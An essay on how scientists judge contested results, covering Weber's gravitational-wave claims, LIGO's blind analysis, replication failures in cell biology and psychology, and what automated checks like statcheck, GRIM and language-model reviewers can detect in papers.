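Weber's detector was a large aluminium bar, hung from a wire in a vacuum. A passing wave would make the bar vibrate slightly, and crystals attached to it would turn the vibration into an electrical signal. Other disturbances produce peaks in the signal too, so Weber counted only peaks that were above a threshold and appeared at the same moment in two bars far apart. To estimate how many peaks would coincide by chance, he shifted one bar's record in time against the other's and counted again. A real wave should produce extra coincidences only when the shift is zero.

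Joseph Weber reported about seven peaks a day, according to *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Feiten's summary of Collins's chapter on the case. That was about a thousand times the rate physicists expected from Einstein's theory, according to Franklin's *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (2010). Several groups still thought the claim credible enough to build their own detectors. James Levine, one of the critics, later said he had been persuaded most by a daily pattern in the peaks, which seemed to follow Weber's bar detector as it turned towards the centre of the galaxy. The pattern later disappeared. Franklin points out that it also had the wrong period. The Earth does not block gravitational waves, so the peaks should have come every 12 hours instead of every 24.

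### The experimenters' regress

Six other experiments failed to find the waves. Unlike the laser builders, these physicists had no agreed sign of success, and Collins argued that this left them going round in a circle, which he called the experimenters' regress:

1. To find out whether detectable waves reach the Earth, physicists have to build a good detector and look.
2. To find out whether a detector is good, they have to see whether it gives the correct result.
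3. The correct result is a signal if the waves are there, and no signal if they aren't.
4. Whether the waves are there is what they were trying to find out.

If a detector recorded nothing, there might therefore be no waves, or its builders might have done the work badly. Weber criticised all six experiments that contradicted him, and his own critics found fault with five of them. Physicists could also have reconciled the results by changing their view of the waves. For example, if the other bars responded to a different frequency from Weber's, physicists could have concluded that the waves occurred only at his frequency.

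Collins interviewed the physicists in 1972 and again in 1975, and asked why they believed one group over another. Their reasons included the experimenter's honesty, personality, nationality and way of presenting results, the size of the laboratory, and whether the experimenter worked in industry or at a university. One physicist remarked that "all this has very little to do with science", but added that he could not critique Weber's experiment as carefully as he would like. Collins inferred that no set of scientific criteria could have settled the matter. Feiten rightly objects that this doesn't follow, since people may rely on reputation even when better criteria exist, as a physicist with little time might.

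In Collins's account, no single negative result was decisive, and a forceful publication by Richard Garwin's group tipped the balance. A member of the group told him that an ordinary paper reporting that they had found nothing "would have just sunk without trace".

### Which of Weber's faults could a checklist have caught?

Allan Franklin, a philosopher and historian of physics, thinks that ordinary criteria were enough to reject Weber's claims. In *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1999), Franklin takes Collins to be a sceptic about experimental evidence in general. In his later paper, he explains why Weber's critics were more credible. They had exchanged data and programs and confirmed each other's results. They had also tried Weber's preferred method of analysis on their own data and still found nothing, and they had identified several faults in his work.

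Weber admitted that an error in his computer program had created false coincidences between the two bars. A reviewer following a written rule to run the code on pure noise could have found this error. He had also reported coincidences between two detectors whose data had been taken four hours apart. A rule to compare the clocks first would have caught that too. The clock error was especially damaging because no wave could have caused those coincidences, which suggested that his method was finding them in noise. Neither check would have worked on the published paper alone, because the reviewer would have needed the program and the time records.

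The dispute over thresholds is harder to settle with a check. Critics accused Weber of adjusting the threshold until he got the largest effect. Garwin and Levine showed in a simulation that this could produce a signal from nothing, and Peter Kafka showed the same with real data. In *Two Kinds of Case Study and a New Agreement* (2016), Franklin and Collins repeat an unnamed physicist's story that Weber would try twelve ways of making a signal and twenty ways of setting the threshold, though they warn that the story is second-hand. If those 240 attempts were independent, pure noise would produce at least one excess of three standard deviations about 28 per cent of the time. Attempts on the same data aren't independent, so this figure is only a rough guide.

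A rubric could easily require experimenters to fix the threshold before they look at the result. To apply it to Weber, a judge would need a record of every threshold he tried, but a paper normally reports only the one the experimenter kept.

In 1976 Weber published a defence that showed his results at many thresholds. The excess was 2.1 standard deviations at the lowest threshold, where there were about 10,000 accidental coincidences, and 3.0 at the highest, where there were 62. Over part of the range between, it was more than four. This answers the charge that the effect appeared at only one setting. It doesn't rule out luck, because a chance excess among the strong peaks will also show up at lower thresholds, which include those peaks too. Nobody replied in print. Franklin thinks the only way to check the claim might have been to let another physicist reanalyse Weber's data.

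The critics' best test was calibration. They put pulses of known energy into their bars and detected them with their own analysis, but neither they nor Weber could find such pulses with Weber's method. The criterion that a method should find a planted signal is easy to write down, and a judge can apply it without knowing whether gravitational waves exist.

Calibrating with a planted pulse assumes that the pulse resembles a real wave. Weber argued that since his method worked on real waves, they must be longer than the critics' pulses. Another physicist objected that an electrical pulse pushes on one end of the bar, while a gravitational wave acts on all of it, and he tried to calibrate his own detector with a small rotating bar instead. In *Paper 3*, a note on his website, Collins argues that Weber could have held out for longer if he had rejected electrical calibration altogether. According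 to Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, Franklin considers calibration a reasonable way to validate a result whatever one's interpretation of it, while Collins thinks physicists need an agreement from outside the experiment before calibration can settle anything.

Collins is right that a determined defender can always find another way to explain contrary evidence, but each explanation is a claim about the world, and physicists could test several of Weber's. He had suggested in 1970 that a wave might release energy already stored in the bar, which would make his detector far more sensitive than it looked. Ronald Drever and his colleagues sent pulses too weak to detect into their own bar for two months, and none became visible. They then sent in trains of five equal pulses. If the bar had been releasing stored energy,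 the first pulse should have gained the most, but they saw no significant difference. Drever had also looked for the longer waves that Weber came to favour, and found none. After enough failures like these, it is reasonable to stop believing the original claim, though there is no rule for how many are enough.

Collins says that Franklin misread him as claiming that Weber's critics were irrational and that replication is impossible. "I argue neither", he writes. By the time of their joint chapter, the two were on good terms and agreed that social factors play some part in the acceptance of any result, but they still disagreed about historical method and about what particular physicists had intended. Franklin had relied mainly on publications and Collins on interviews. When Franklin later talked to some of Weber's critics, he heard much harsher comments than they had published, so a reviewer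 who read only the journals would have underestimated how harshly they judged the work.

### When to stop answering

By Franklin's count, other papers cited Weber's 1970 article 149 times and his 1976 defence 14 times, three of them by Weber himself. The physicists were following a norm that a person who has lost credibility on a subject is not owed a reply to each new defence. This norm would be hard to write as a rule, because the writer would have to define when a person has lost credibility.

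Physicists did not dismiss everything Weber claimed without checking it. In 1984 he claimed that a sapphire crystal small enough to hold in one hand could detect neutrinos, particles so elusive that a well-known experiment used 100,000 gallons of cleaning fluid to catch a few. Several theorists explained why he was wrong, and one calculated that the force should be 23 orders of magnitude smaller than Weber said he had measured. James Franson and Bryan Jacobs still built an apparatus to test the claim, because they held that "potentially important experiments should be repeated" whether or not anyone understood the results in theory. They made 22 runs and did not see the effect. An oversight system that kept a single reputation score for each author would have missed that physicists treated Weber's new claim differently from his old one.

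### A well-written paper that nobody followed up

Physicists at least gave Weber's first claim a hearing. Collins later studied how they decide that a paper doesn't deserve one. He sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper that radically criticised the standard detectors, which send laser light through a vacuum. A university physics professor had written the paper, and one respondent praised its text, equations and figures, adding "This man knows how to write a scientific paper." But they all recognised it as fringe science and chose not to study it further.

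Collins and Thorne list eight reasons, the first of which is Collins's own explanation and the rest of which came from the physicists. The rules in this table, and most of the objections to them, are attempts to turn each reason into a criterion a judge could apply.

| Reason | Possible rule | Problem with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training directs attention elsewhere | Reject papers that deny a basic assumption of the field | It would reject the paper even if its thesis were right |
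| Tacit aspects of style | None that anyone has stated, though experts could sort examples | Nobody knows where the line falls, and authors can copy a style |
| Never heard of the journal | Accept only journals on a list | Somebody has to keep the list, and new journals start off it |
| Never heard of the author | Require earlier papers in the field | Every newcomer fails |
| Never seen this article or a similar one by the author | Search for the author's related work | The first paper on a new idea fails |
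| The author has achieved little | Set a minimum number of papers or citations | Any number is arbitrary, and Weber would have passed most of them |
| The journal and paper keep citing the same few people | Set a maximum share of such citations | Small new fields do this too |
| Typical anti-relativity paper, past its sell-by date | Keep a list of closed topics | Somebody has to decide when a topic closes and what would reopen it |

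Collins and Thorne recognise the problem with the citation rule and wonder whether their own article would break it, given how often it cites Collins. The last reason is the most promising as a rule because it summarises actual history. Physicists examined objections to relativity for a long time and did not find them convincing. A rubric could include that history and allow an exception for a paper with a new argument, although a reader would have to know the old arguments to recognise a new one.

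None of the eight reasons for disbelief is a mistake in a paper's physics. Five of them depend mostly on the author's name, the journal or the pattern of citations, so a reviewer could hardly use them if those were removed from the paper. The physicists were deciding how to spend their time, and weak clues are sensible for that, but they would be poor grounds for telling an author that the paper is wrong.

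The survey is limited evidence because Collins picked a paper he expected the physicists to ignore, and people may not accurately report why they ignored something. He also didn't send them a sound paper by an equally unknown author, so we can't tell how often the same instincts lead them to reject good work.

Outsiders find it hard to tell fringe claims about gravitational waves from mainstream ones. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), written by non-physicists, compares ChatGPT's answers about gravitational waves with those of a model based on ten papers from viXra, a preprint server for work outside the mainstream. It reports that its writers could not have told which answers were fringe without help from specialists.

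### The aeroplane over Hanford

Critics had faulted Weber for adjusting his analysis to get the answer he preferred, and LIGO had a thorough written procedure to prevent this. Its analysts chose all their thresholds "blind", using only a small part of the data that they called the playground. They then applied those thresholds to the rest of the data and accepted whatever came out.

*Upper limits on gravitational wave bursts in LIGO's second science run* describes how this procedure ran into trouble in early 2003. The search covered just under ten days of data and found 16 events that appeared in all three detectors (two at Hanford, Washington, and one at Livingston, Louisiana). A test of whether the signals had the same shape removed 15, leaving one. The chance of an accidental event getting this far was only about 5 per cent.

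The team found that microphones at Hanford had picked up a loud noise at the time of the surviving candidate. The noise's pitch shifted from building to building, as it would if an aeroplane were flying over towards the nearby airport at Pasco. Earlier tests, in which staff deliberately made noise near the detectors, showed that sound could account for the Hanford signals. The much weaker signal at Livingston looked like an ordinary fluctuation.

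If the team had been claiming a discovery, their written principles would have agreed with common sense, because they had decided in advance not to count a surprising event as a detection until they had looked for other causes. But they wanted to publish an upper limit on how often bursts of gravitational waves occur, and the blind procedure required them to count every event that passed the tests. They had looked at a few tens of the hundreds of channels that monitor the detectors and their surroundings, but had adopted no rule for throwing out events based on those channels, so they had to count the event caused by the aeroplane as a candidate gravitational wave.

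Physics World's *The ghost in the machine*, a review of Collins's book *Gravity's Ghost*, describes the debates over whether to remove the event as vigorous and often heated. Both sides had a good case, because keeping the event meant publishing a number everybody knew was too high, but removing it meant changing the analysis after seeing the result. People who do that tend to look for excuses to remove an event only when they don't like it.

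The team removed the event, along with all the other noisy periods, which made up 0.7 per cent of the data. To correct for this, they simulated what would happen if analysts were prepared to invent other exclusions in the same way, and found that they had to calculate the limit at 92 per cent confidence to be sure of a true 90 per cent. The published limit was 0.26 bursts a day. Standard tables for the method give about 0.25 if the event is deleted without this correction, and about 0.43 if it stays in.

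Under this norm, practitioners may depart from a written rule when following it would mean reporting something they know to be false, but they must say so openly and allow for the bias the departure could introduce. An AI judge that compared the analysis with the agreed protocol would correctly flag a violation. But if it treated the violation as proof of bad work, it would penalize practitioners for choosing the more honest option.

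LIGO soon made the exception a rule. Di Credico, in *Gravitational wave burst vetoes in the LIGO S2 and S3 data analyses*, reports that for the next run LIGO excluded any period when the noise between 62 and 100 hertz exceeded a set level. Staff also made the detectors 100 to 1,000 times less sensitive to sound. But Di Credico adds that the choice of which channels to use for such exclusions "can not be readily automated", because the analyst has to weigh how many false events a channel would remove against how much good data would be lost. That assessment is about 20 years old, and slides from LIGO (2017) already propose training a machine-learning algorithm to classify the detectors' glitches. The slides also note that faults change from hour to hour as staff work on the detectors, so any fixed list of faults would go out of date.

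### What a wrong dismissal costs

How suspicious a reviewer should be depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose that acting on a false signal costs *F*, missing a real one costs *M*, and the signal has a probability *p* of being real. Acting is the better choice when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Collins suggests that Weber may have brought the wrong values from his wartime service on a submarine chaser. If acting on a false signal wastes a few depth charges and missing a real one sinks the ship, *F* is tiny compared with *M*, and it makes sense to act on almost any signal. The same habit does much more harm in physics, where a false discovery can waste years of other laboratories' work.

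A flag on Weber's clock would have taken an afternoon to check, even if the clock had been right. A reviewer who refuses to read a paper loses nothing, but if the idea is good, the author and everyone who might have used it lose out. One of Collins's respondents volunteered, "yes, I know about the risk in missing an unknown Einstein", and another thought it possible in principle, but unlikely, that the author had seen something everyone else had missed. Collins and Thorne add that physicists would not want statistical measures of relevance to replace their own judgement, because the literature contains almost nothing about a radical idea when it first appears.

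Even a false claim can be worth hearing. A strict filter might have rejected Weber's first results because the rate was a thousand times too high, and the results were indeed wrong. But J. Anthony Tyson and R. P. Giffard, who concluded in 1978 that Weber had not seen gravitational waves, also wrote that none of the field's research would have been happening without him. Somebody else might have started it later. LIGO finally detected the waves in September 2015 and announced the detection the following February, as Collins (2016) recalls in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*.

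LIGO also tested its own scepticism by letting a few people secretly plant false signals for their colleagues to assess. *Gravity's Ghost* (Collins, 2011) describes 18 months of argument over a burst recorded in September 2007, which the physicists knew might be a plant. They had a written checklist by October of that year, which *Gravity's Ghost Table of Contents* lists as an appendix, but it did not end the argument. Planted signals help show how often a group misses a real signal, but there is no equally simple way to test how often it dismisses a brilliant idea from someone unknown.

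Physicists are less likely to all ignore a good paper if they judge it separately. Suppose each of 20 readers has a 90 per cent chance of ignoring a paper that deserves attention. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them ignore it is about 12 per cent. If they all rely on one AI judge with the same error rate, the chance is 90 per cent. Real readers share much of their training, so the benefit is smaller, but they don't all use the same threshold. In *Paper 4*, Collins describes groups that worked with later versions of Weber's bars in the 1990s. The groups at Frascati in Italy and Perth in Australia were willing to publish doubtful coincidences earlier than the group at Louisiana State University. An AI judge trained on Louisiana's decisions would have flagged the other two groups for breaking a norm they didn't share.

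## When a replication fails, is missing skill the cause?

When other groups found no gravitational waves, Weber criticised their experiments. Biologists and psychologists often respond similarly when someone fails to replicate their work, saying that the replicators lacked some skill or left out a step that no paper mentions. The other explanation is that the effect did not exist, or was much smaller than the first paper reported.

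A replication can fail because the replicators lacked skill or because the original finding was wrong, and the failure alone doesn't show which. This is one form of the experimenters' regress. Collins and Evans, in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, hold that in new research, judging the experimenters' competence is the only way to choose between conflicting results. Derksen, in *Cultures of Trial and Error*, an essay on social psychology, agrees that no single failure is decisive, but argues that repeated failures make a claim harder and harder to defend. Researchers in cell biology and psychology have also found ways to test whether missing skill was the cause.

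### A year of looking in the wrong places

Some scientists, including the cell biologist Mina Bissell, think replicators give up too soon. In *The risks of the replication drive*, Bissell (2013) explains that people in her laboratory often need months, and sometimes a year, to repeat the laboratory's earlier experiments, even though they can ask the original authors. Many of the cells they use react to very small changes in their surroundings, which a newcomer might not notice. An outsider who declares the work irreproducible after trying for six months may be wrong, and may put others off a promising idea.

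Bissell writes that with time and care, people have always managed to replicate her laboratory's data. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because we would also need to know how many attempts failed. If each attempt to replicate a non-existent effect has a 5 per cent chance of seeming to work, a team that keeps trying until it succeeds has a better than even chance of doing so within 14 attempts.

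But in one case involving her laboratory, a hidden detail did matter. Hines and colleagues published the case in 2014, and the Good Science Project's *Hot Dogs, Cancer Cells, Replication, and AI* (2024) retells it. Bissell's group at Berkeley and a group at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston were both sorting cells from human breast tissue. Their machines identified each cell by the fluorescent labels attached to it, which gave a profile of the cell types in a sample. Each laboratory got consistent profiles, but they differed from the other laboratory's.

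For a year the groups compared everything they could think of, including instruments, tissue sources, culture media, enzymes and staining. None of it explained the difference. Then they worked side by side, so each could watch every step of the other's method. Both used collagenase, an enzyme that breaks up the tissue and frees the cells, but one laboratory stirred the mixture at 300 to 500 revolutions per minute for six to eight hours, and the other stirred it at 80 for 18 to 24 hours. Nobody had mentioned the speed because it seemed too routine to matter.

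The Good Science Project calls the stirring rate the only difference that mattered, although by its own figures the times differed too. Work on mice also suggests that this step is delicate. *Murine mammary stem/progenitor cell isolation* (2016) reports that a slow overnight digestion gave consistent results, while published fast methods released very few cells of one important type. It concludes that the fast methods were hard to repeat without every detail from the people who devised them, not that they were wrong.

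Both breast-cancer laboratories could repeat their own results, so neither was clumsy. One number in a protocol would have been enough to specify the stirring, so nobody needed to develop a feel for it. The Good Science Project therefore doubts that "tacit knowledge" is the right name for what was missing. In Collins's terms, it was unrecognized knowledge, like the length of the laser's lead.

Papers leave out many details that replicators need. The Good Science Project cites a large replication effort that planned to repeat 193 cancer experiments from 53 papers. The replicators could not design a protocol for any of these experiments from the paper alone, and they ended up repeating 50. This shows that replicators often lack information, but not that the missing information caused any particular failure.

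### Five centres with the same cells and drugs

In *A Multi-center Study on the Reproducibility of Drug-Response Assays*, Niepel, Hafner and colleagues (2019) tried to remove as many differences between laboratories as they could in advance. Five American research centres tested eight drugs on the same line of human breast cells. One centre sent the others identical batches of cells, drugs and ingredients for the culture medium, along with a detailed protocol. The centres' estimates of a drug's potency still differed by up to 200-fold.

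The researchers measured how far a drug slows the growth of cells. If a dish starts with *x*₀ living cells, and after three days has *x* cells with the drug or *x*ₙ without it, the growth-rate value is

GR = 2^[log₂(*x*/*x*₀) / log₂(*x*ₙ/*x*₀)] − 1

A value of 1 means the drug has no effect, 0 means the cell count has stopped rising, and a negative value means cells are dying. The potency is the dose that brings the value down to 0.5.

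The formula uses a count of living cells. Most of the centres counted them under a microscope, but one used a popular kit that measures ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. This is usually a reasonable substitute because more living cells contain more ATP. But some drugs change cells' size or how they use energy. Suppose untreated cells quadruple in three days and a drug stops growth completely. The correct value is 0, but if each treated cell now holds twice as much ATP, the formula gives 0.41 with the kit's reading.

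When one centre ran the two methods side by side, their values at the strongest effect differed by 0.61 for the drug etoposide and 0.57 for palbociclib, but by only 0.03 for neratinib. A pilot test with neratinib alone would have suggested that the kit was fine.

The image-processing software caused another difference. At one centre it counted some dead cells as living and counted cells with several nuclei more than once. The researchers reproduced that centre's odd results in a single laboratory by switching software. A third source of error was the plastic plates, where cells grew unevenly in some regions. The researchers dealt with this by having a robot place the doses at random.

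The researchers had expected genetic differences between stocks of the cells to matter a good deal, but these mattered less than how people plated and counted the cells. They had also hoped to find the causes by comparing the centres' data. This failed because, as they put it, "most examples of irreproducibility are themselves irreproducible", so they had to vary one thing at a time in one laboratory.

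Two years after the first round, an experienced scientist and a new technician who had never done this kind of assay each repeated the measurements. Their results were indistinguishable from the earlier ones. The technician's potency estimates had a typical error of about 1.17-fold. Across the five centres, 90 per cent of the final estimates had a standard error within about 2.5-fold. Standard error and range are different measures, but the improvement on the original 200-fold range was clearly large. One centre still used the ATP kit, which partly explains the remaining disagreement.

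The technician's success is good evidence that the assay does not take years of practice. It doesn't show that the written protocol was enough, because the technician trained at a centre with long experience of the assay and had the use of its robots. Results can also agree with each other and still be wrong. According to the protocol, crowding the cells until they barely grow could give very repeatable results that make them look resistant to a drug. The Glasgow physicists' runs with a poor thread were also consistent but misleading.

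A shared protocol had not been enough to make results agree elsewhere. *Assessment of pharmacogenomic agreement* (2016) compares two sites that tested two drugs on the same panel of cells with identical protocols. The correlations between the sites were only 0.57 and 0.39, about the same as between two projects that used different protocols. The paper attributes much of the disagreement to technical and biological noise. Niepel and colleagues' results suggest that researchers can find the causes of at least some of this apparent noise, but the team estimates that making a large study of this kind reproducible adds about 20 per cent to its cost.

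### Moving the cells instead of the people

One of Bissell's own examples gives another reason not to assume that the replicators lacked skill. Scientists at the biotechnology company Genentech, who had worked in her laboratory and knew its methods intimately, told her that they could not reproduce the structure of her cell colonies. When the two groups exchanged cells and gels, they found that the problem was in the cells, which Genentech had obtained from an outside cell bank.

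*Genetic variability in a frozen batch of MCF-7 cells* (2016) describes a more formal exchange. Laboratories at Brown and Johns Hopkins bought breast-cancer cells from the same lot, trained their staff formally and followed strict protocols. All nine genetic markers matched on the standard identity test. But the two sets of cells differed in appearance, in gene activity and in what the laboratories most wanted to measure, their growth in response to the hormone estradiol.

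Johns Hopkins then shipped its cells to Brown, where one person tested both sets. The difference remained, so it could not have come from a difference in skill between two operators. The paper's title attributes it to genetic variation within the frozen batch. Niepel and colleagues had expected the same explanation for their own cells and then rejected it, so a reviewer can't settle one case by pointing to the other.

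### Expert advice in psychology

Psychologists could test the skill explanation after a large project repeated 100 published experiments. The project reported in 2015 that only 36 of the 97 testable original findings had replicated. In 11 cases, the original authors had raised concerns about the design before data collection, and the replicators had not resolved them. Only one of those 11 replications succeeded, and critics argued that ignoring the original authors' advice was a likely reason for the failures.

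Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues (2020), in *Many Labs 5*, repeated ten of the 11 experiments in two versions. One used the 2015 protocol. The other used a protocol that they revised to meet the original authors' objections and then sent for peer review by those authors, or by other experts if the authors were unavailable or unwilling. Some reviewers asked for participants more like the original ones, and others for materials better suited to the new setting. The teams made every change they could afford that the reviewers considered important. In all, 13,955 people took part at 59 sites.

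| Version | Median effect (*r*) | Median number of participants | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original studies | .37 | 76 | 10 of 10 |
| 2015 replications | .11 | 85.5 | 1 of 10 |
| New replications, 2015 protocol | .04 | 562.5 | 0 of 10 |
| New replications, revised protocol | .05 | 629.5 | 2 of 10 |

The effect is given as a correlation, and its square is the share of the variation in people's responses that the effect accounts for, so .37 corresponds to about 14 per cent and .05 to a quarter of one per cent. In the main analysis, expert revision raised the effect by .002, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −.04 to .04. If the original studies' effect sizes had been right, about nine of the ten revised replications should have been significant.

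In one of the two significant cases, the revised protocol did better than the old one (*p* = .012). The expert advice may have helped, but if it made no difference anywhere, ten independent comparisons would still have about an 11 per cent chance of producing at least one result that strong.

Several of the original effects may be real but small. When Ebersole and colleagues combined all the data, four of the ten effects were statistically significant, and none was larger than .15. A study with 76 participants needs a correlation of roughly .23 to reach significance. If the true correlation is .07, such a study will usually miss it, and will reach significance only when chance more than triples the estimate. Journals that prefer significant results will then publish these overestimates, and replicators who can't reproduce them will look incompetent.

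The experiment tested only the expertise that someone can put into a review. An expert who ran the sessions in person might do something useful without realising it. But if that kind of skill were common in some laboratories and absent in others, the results should have varied a lot between sites, and in nine of the ten studies they varied very little. Of the 111 replication results, including those from 2015, only four were as large as the original.

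Missing skill can plausibly explain repeated failures to replicate a real effect, but only if very few laboratories have the skill. Suppose that six laboratories attempt the replication, and that a skilled one would find the effect 95 per cent of the time and an unskilled one never. If half of all laboratories have the skill, the chance that all six fail is about 2 per cent. If only one in ten has it, the chance is about 55 per cent. But if the skill is that rare, the people who claim to have it should be able to demonstrate it.

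Ebersole and colleagues chose experiments whose replications had already mostly failed, so their results don't show how often advice helps when an effect is definitely real. *Many Labs 4*, a related project, repeated a classic experiment on how thoughts of death affect people's attitudes. Some laboratories received advice from the original authors, and others worked without it. The effect appeared in neither group, so the project could not show whether the advice made a difference. A better test would start with an effect that some laboratories can produce reliably, as the laser builders could.

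Experts may also be poor at guessing which replications will work. Ebersole and colleagues gave psychologists both versions of each protocol and invited them to bet on the outcomes. The 31 traders expected about three in ten replications to succeed with either version, so they did not think the revisions would help much. But their bets on individual studies were almost unrelated to the results. This is weak evidence because there were so few successes to predict, although it should make us cautious about a reviewer who claims to see from a protocol that an experiment will fail.

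### What replicators now write down

Collins had to visit laboratories to find out what their papers left out, but replicators now do some of this work themselves. In *Replication after Collins*, Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2026) compare his conclusions with their own ethnography of replication in psychology. They find that repeating a study makes researchers think about what should count as the same experiment and the same result, and about the role of skill, experience, judgement and feeling. They suggest that replicators can be seen as ethnographers of their own science.

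The same four ethnographers had earlier written a paper, *Replication studies in the Netherlands* (Derksen, Meirmans and colleagues, 2024), with many of the researchers they were following. Most of those researchers had funding from a Dutch programme for repeating influential studies. The paper draws on 68 interviews, observations of experiments and meetings, and a workshop, and reports that original papers often mention design and analysis decisions too briefly or not at all, especially older papers that had to fit a strict word limit. Some authors may hide questionable choices, but more often they wrongly assume that everyone in the field does things their way. A study also involves so many decisions that some almost inevitably go unreported, and the original authors can't always remember them later.

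Many of the replicators said the experience made them think about what someone would need to repeat their own work. Derksen and colleagues recommend putting full materials and methods in an open repository, since few readers of a paper want 40 pages on every tiny decision. They also mention a standard way of naming and arranging brain scan files. But standards can give false confidence. In one medical project, the countries used the same disease codes but recorded them so differently that the replicators at first misread their results.

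Niepel and colleagues' printed protocol shows how much craft people can write down once they have had to look for it. Newly filled plates should stay on the bench for 20 minutes, because vibration from the incubator's shelves can make the cells settle unevenly. If people open the incubator often, the plates should go in a plastic food container lined with moist paper towels. The protocol gives the reason for both instructions, so a reader can tell when they apply.

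The Dutch projects also found that following the original work faithfully could reproduce its faults. One team built a replica of the original slide projector, found that it created artefacts, and changed to a computer monitor. Another team could reproduce the original finding with the original method of analysis, which researchers now consider flawed, but not with an updated one. In a case like that, a replicator who seems to have the skill to get the result may only have learned to repeat the error.

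### Telling an explanation from an excuse

Differences between two laboratories are easy to find after a replication fails. *Replication Study* (2019), a repeat of work on colon cancer in mice, lists possible differences in the animals' gut microbes, housing temperature, care staff, bedding and light levels. All of these can affect mouse experiments, and it was honest to mention them. But the same list would fit almost any failed mouse experiment, so it is not evidence that the original result was right.

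The missing-skill explanation deserves more weight if the original authors name the important detail before they know the result. The replicators can then include it, or the authors can predict which laboratories will fail. *Estimating the Replicability of Sports and Exercise Science Research* (2025), for example, describes giving original authors a chance to raise concerns about each replication plan before the work began. If an author approves the plan and finds a fatal flaw in it only after an unwelcome result, the author's case is weaker, though the flaw may still be real.

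For a dispute that has already started, the two sides could run one or more of these tests.

| Test | What would support missing skill | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The original team measures coded samples | It can tell treated samples from untreated ones, and the replicators can't | It can't tell them apart either |
| The laboratories exchange materials | Each laboratory keeps getting its own result with both sets | The difference follows the materials |
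| The laboratories exchange staff | The visitor gets the effect with the replicators' materials and equipment | The visitor fails too |
| The original authors watch video of the sessions without knowing the results | The sessions they judge well run show larger effects | Their judgements are unrelated to the results |

The first test needs few samples. If the original team knows that four of eight coded dishes received the drug, it has a one in 70 chance of picking the right four by guessing. If the team picks correctly, the replicators should take its claim to skill seriously.

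Blinding matters in the other tests too. Bissell recommends that replicators visit the original laboratory or invite one of its members to theirs, and by working together the two breast-cancer laboratories found out why their results differed. But a visitor who knows which samples should respond can influence the result, perhaps by discarding a plate that "looks wrong" only when it contradicts what the visitor expects. The visitor should work without knowing which samples are which. It is better still if the hosts can repeat the result after the visitor leaves, as the Glasgow group did with sapphire.

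Each test also has limits. A visitor may fail because the local water or equipment is different. Psychologists can't send the same participants to another laboratory, so they would have to rely on visiting experimenters and video. Two laboratories that make the same mistake will agree no matter how often they exchange staff.

A reviewer who has only the original paper, the failed replication and the authors' reply can't run any of these tests. The reviewer, whether a person or an AI judge, can still check whether the reply identifies a specific difference, whether its authors raised that difference before the results came in, and whether anyone has changed it to see what happens. If the answer to all three is no, the reviewer should not accept the reply as a defense of the original claim. The reviewer should not take it as proof that the claim is false either, because for a year the two breast-cancer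 laboratories could not have named stirring speed as the difference.

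## Which violations can automated checks find in papers, code and logs?

A reviewer who has only the paper can still check whether its numbers contradict each other, and a program can do this without field-specific knowledge. Psychologists used such programs years before language models could review a paper.

### Checks that need only arithmetic

The free program statcheck looks for wrong *p*-values. It converts an article to plain text, searches for statistical results and recalculates each *p*-value from the other numbers reported with it, as one of its developers explains in LSE's *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics* (2018). This works in psychology because the field's journals require authors to report statistics in a fixed format. For example, in the result *t*(53) = 3.56, *p* < .001, the 53 is the degrees of freedom, here 55 participants minus one for each of the two group averages.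 These values give a *p* of about .0008, so the result is consistent. If the article had printed *p* = .03, statcheck would have flagged it.

*The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985-2013)* reports statcheck results for more than 250,000 *p*-values from eight journals. Half of the papers that used significance tests had at least one inconsistent *p*-value. One paper in eight had an error large enough that it may have changed the conclusion.

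The GRIM test looks for averages that are impossible. Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, explain it with an invented study in which 28 people drink Kool-Aid and then rate, from 1 to 7, how far they believe that pigs can fly. The reported average is 5.19. Everyone gave a whole number, so the ratings must add up to a whole number too. Multiplying 5.19 by 28 gives 145.32, so the total was presumably 145 or 146. But

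145 / 28 = 5.18 and 146 / 28 = 5.21

so no set of 28 ratings has an average of 5.19. The *t*-test above comes from the same invented study, which means that statcheck would have passed a result that GRIM shows to be impossible.

GRIM works best on small groups. With 28 people, only 28 of the 100 possible pairs of digits after the decimal point can occur, so a randomly mistyped average has a 72 per cent chance of being impossible. With 100 people or more, every pair can occur, so the test is useless for a single rating. Brown and Heathers could apply it to 71 of the 260 articles they examined, and 36 of those had at least one impossible average. They asked for the data behind 21 articles and received nine sets, each of which confirmed at least one reporting error.

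Both programs detect errors but don't identify their causes. An impossible average could come from a typo, an unreported dropout or invented data, and GRIM can't distinguish between these or recover the correct number.

### What language models add

A language model can check material that has no fixed format, such as a proof or a description of a dataset. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 published AI papers. One pass listed possible mistakes and another tried to remove the false alarms. The checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, most of them minor. The researchers examined 316 of the reported mistakes by hand and confirmed 263, or 83 per cent. When they planted 90 mistakes in their own papers, the checker found 60 per cent of them.

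One paper described a dataset as having 30 million pairs when it had about 0.3 million. GPT-5 caught the error without a search tool, so it must have learned the true size in training. A specialist might also have caught it, but no arithmetic on the paper's own numbers would have revealed it.

Bianchi and colleagues told the checker not to comment on experimental design, novelty or writing quality. This restriction made the results easier to verify, because people can usually agree on whether a formula is wrong, but it also excluded most of the norms that practitioners leave unwritten. For example, the checker was not supposed to comment on whether six runs on one suspension are enough to measure a crystal, because that is a question of experimental design.

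Models do well in mathematics, where a reader can check an objection by working through the step. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (2026), Castillo-Ramirez describes checking a few dozen published papers with AI. The AI flagged mistakes in five, all of them real. One was a calculation in Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper that had seemed doubtful for some time. Mathematicians rarely publish such corrections, which survive in "the folklore of the community", so a specialist may know not to trust a theorem when a newcomer has no way of finding out. This is relational tacit knowledge, and a model can sometimes recover it by redoing the proof.

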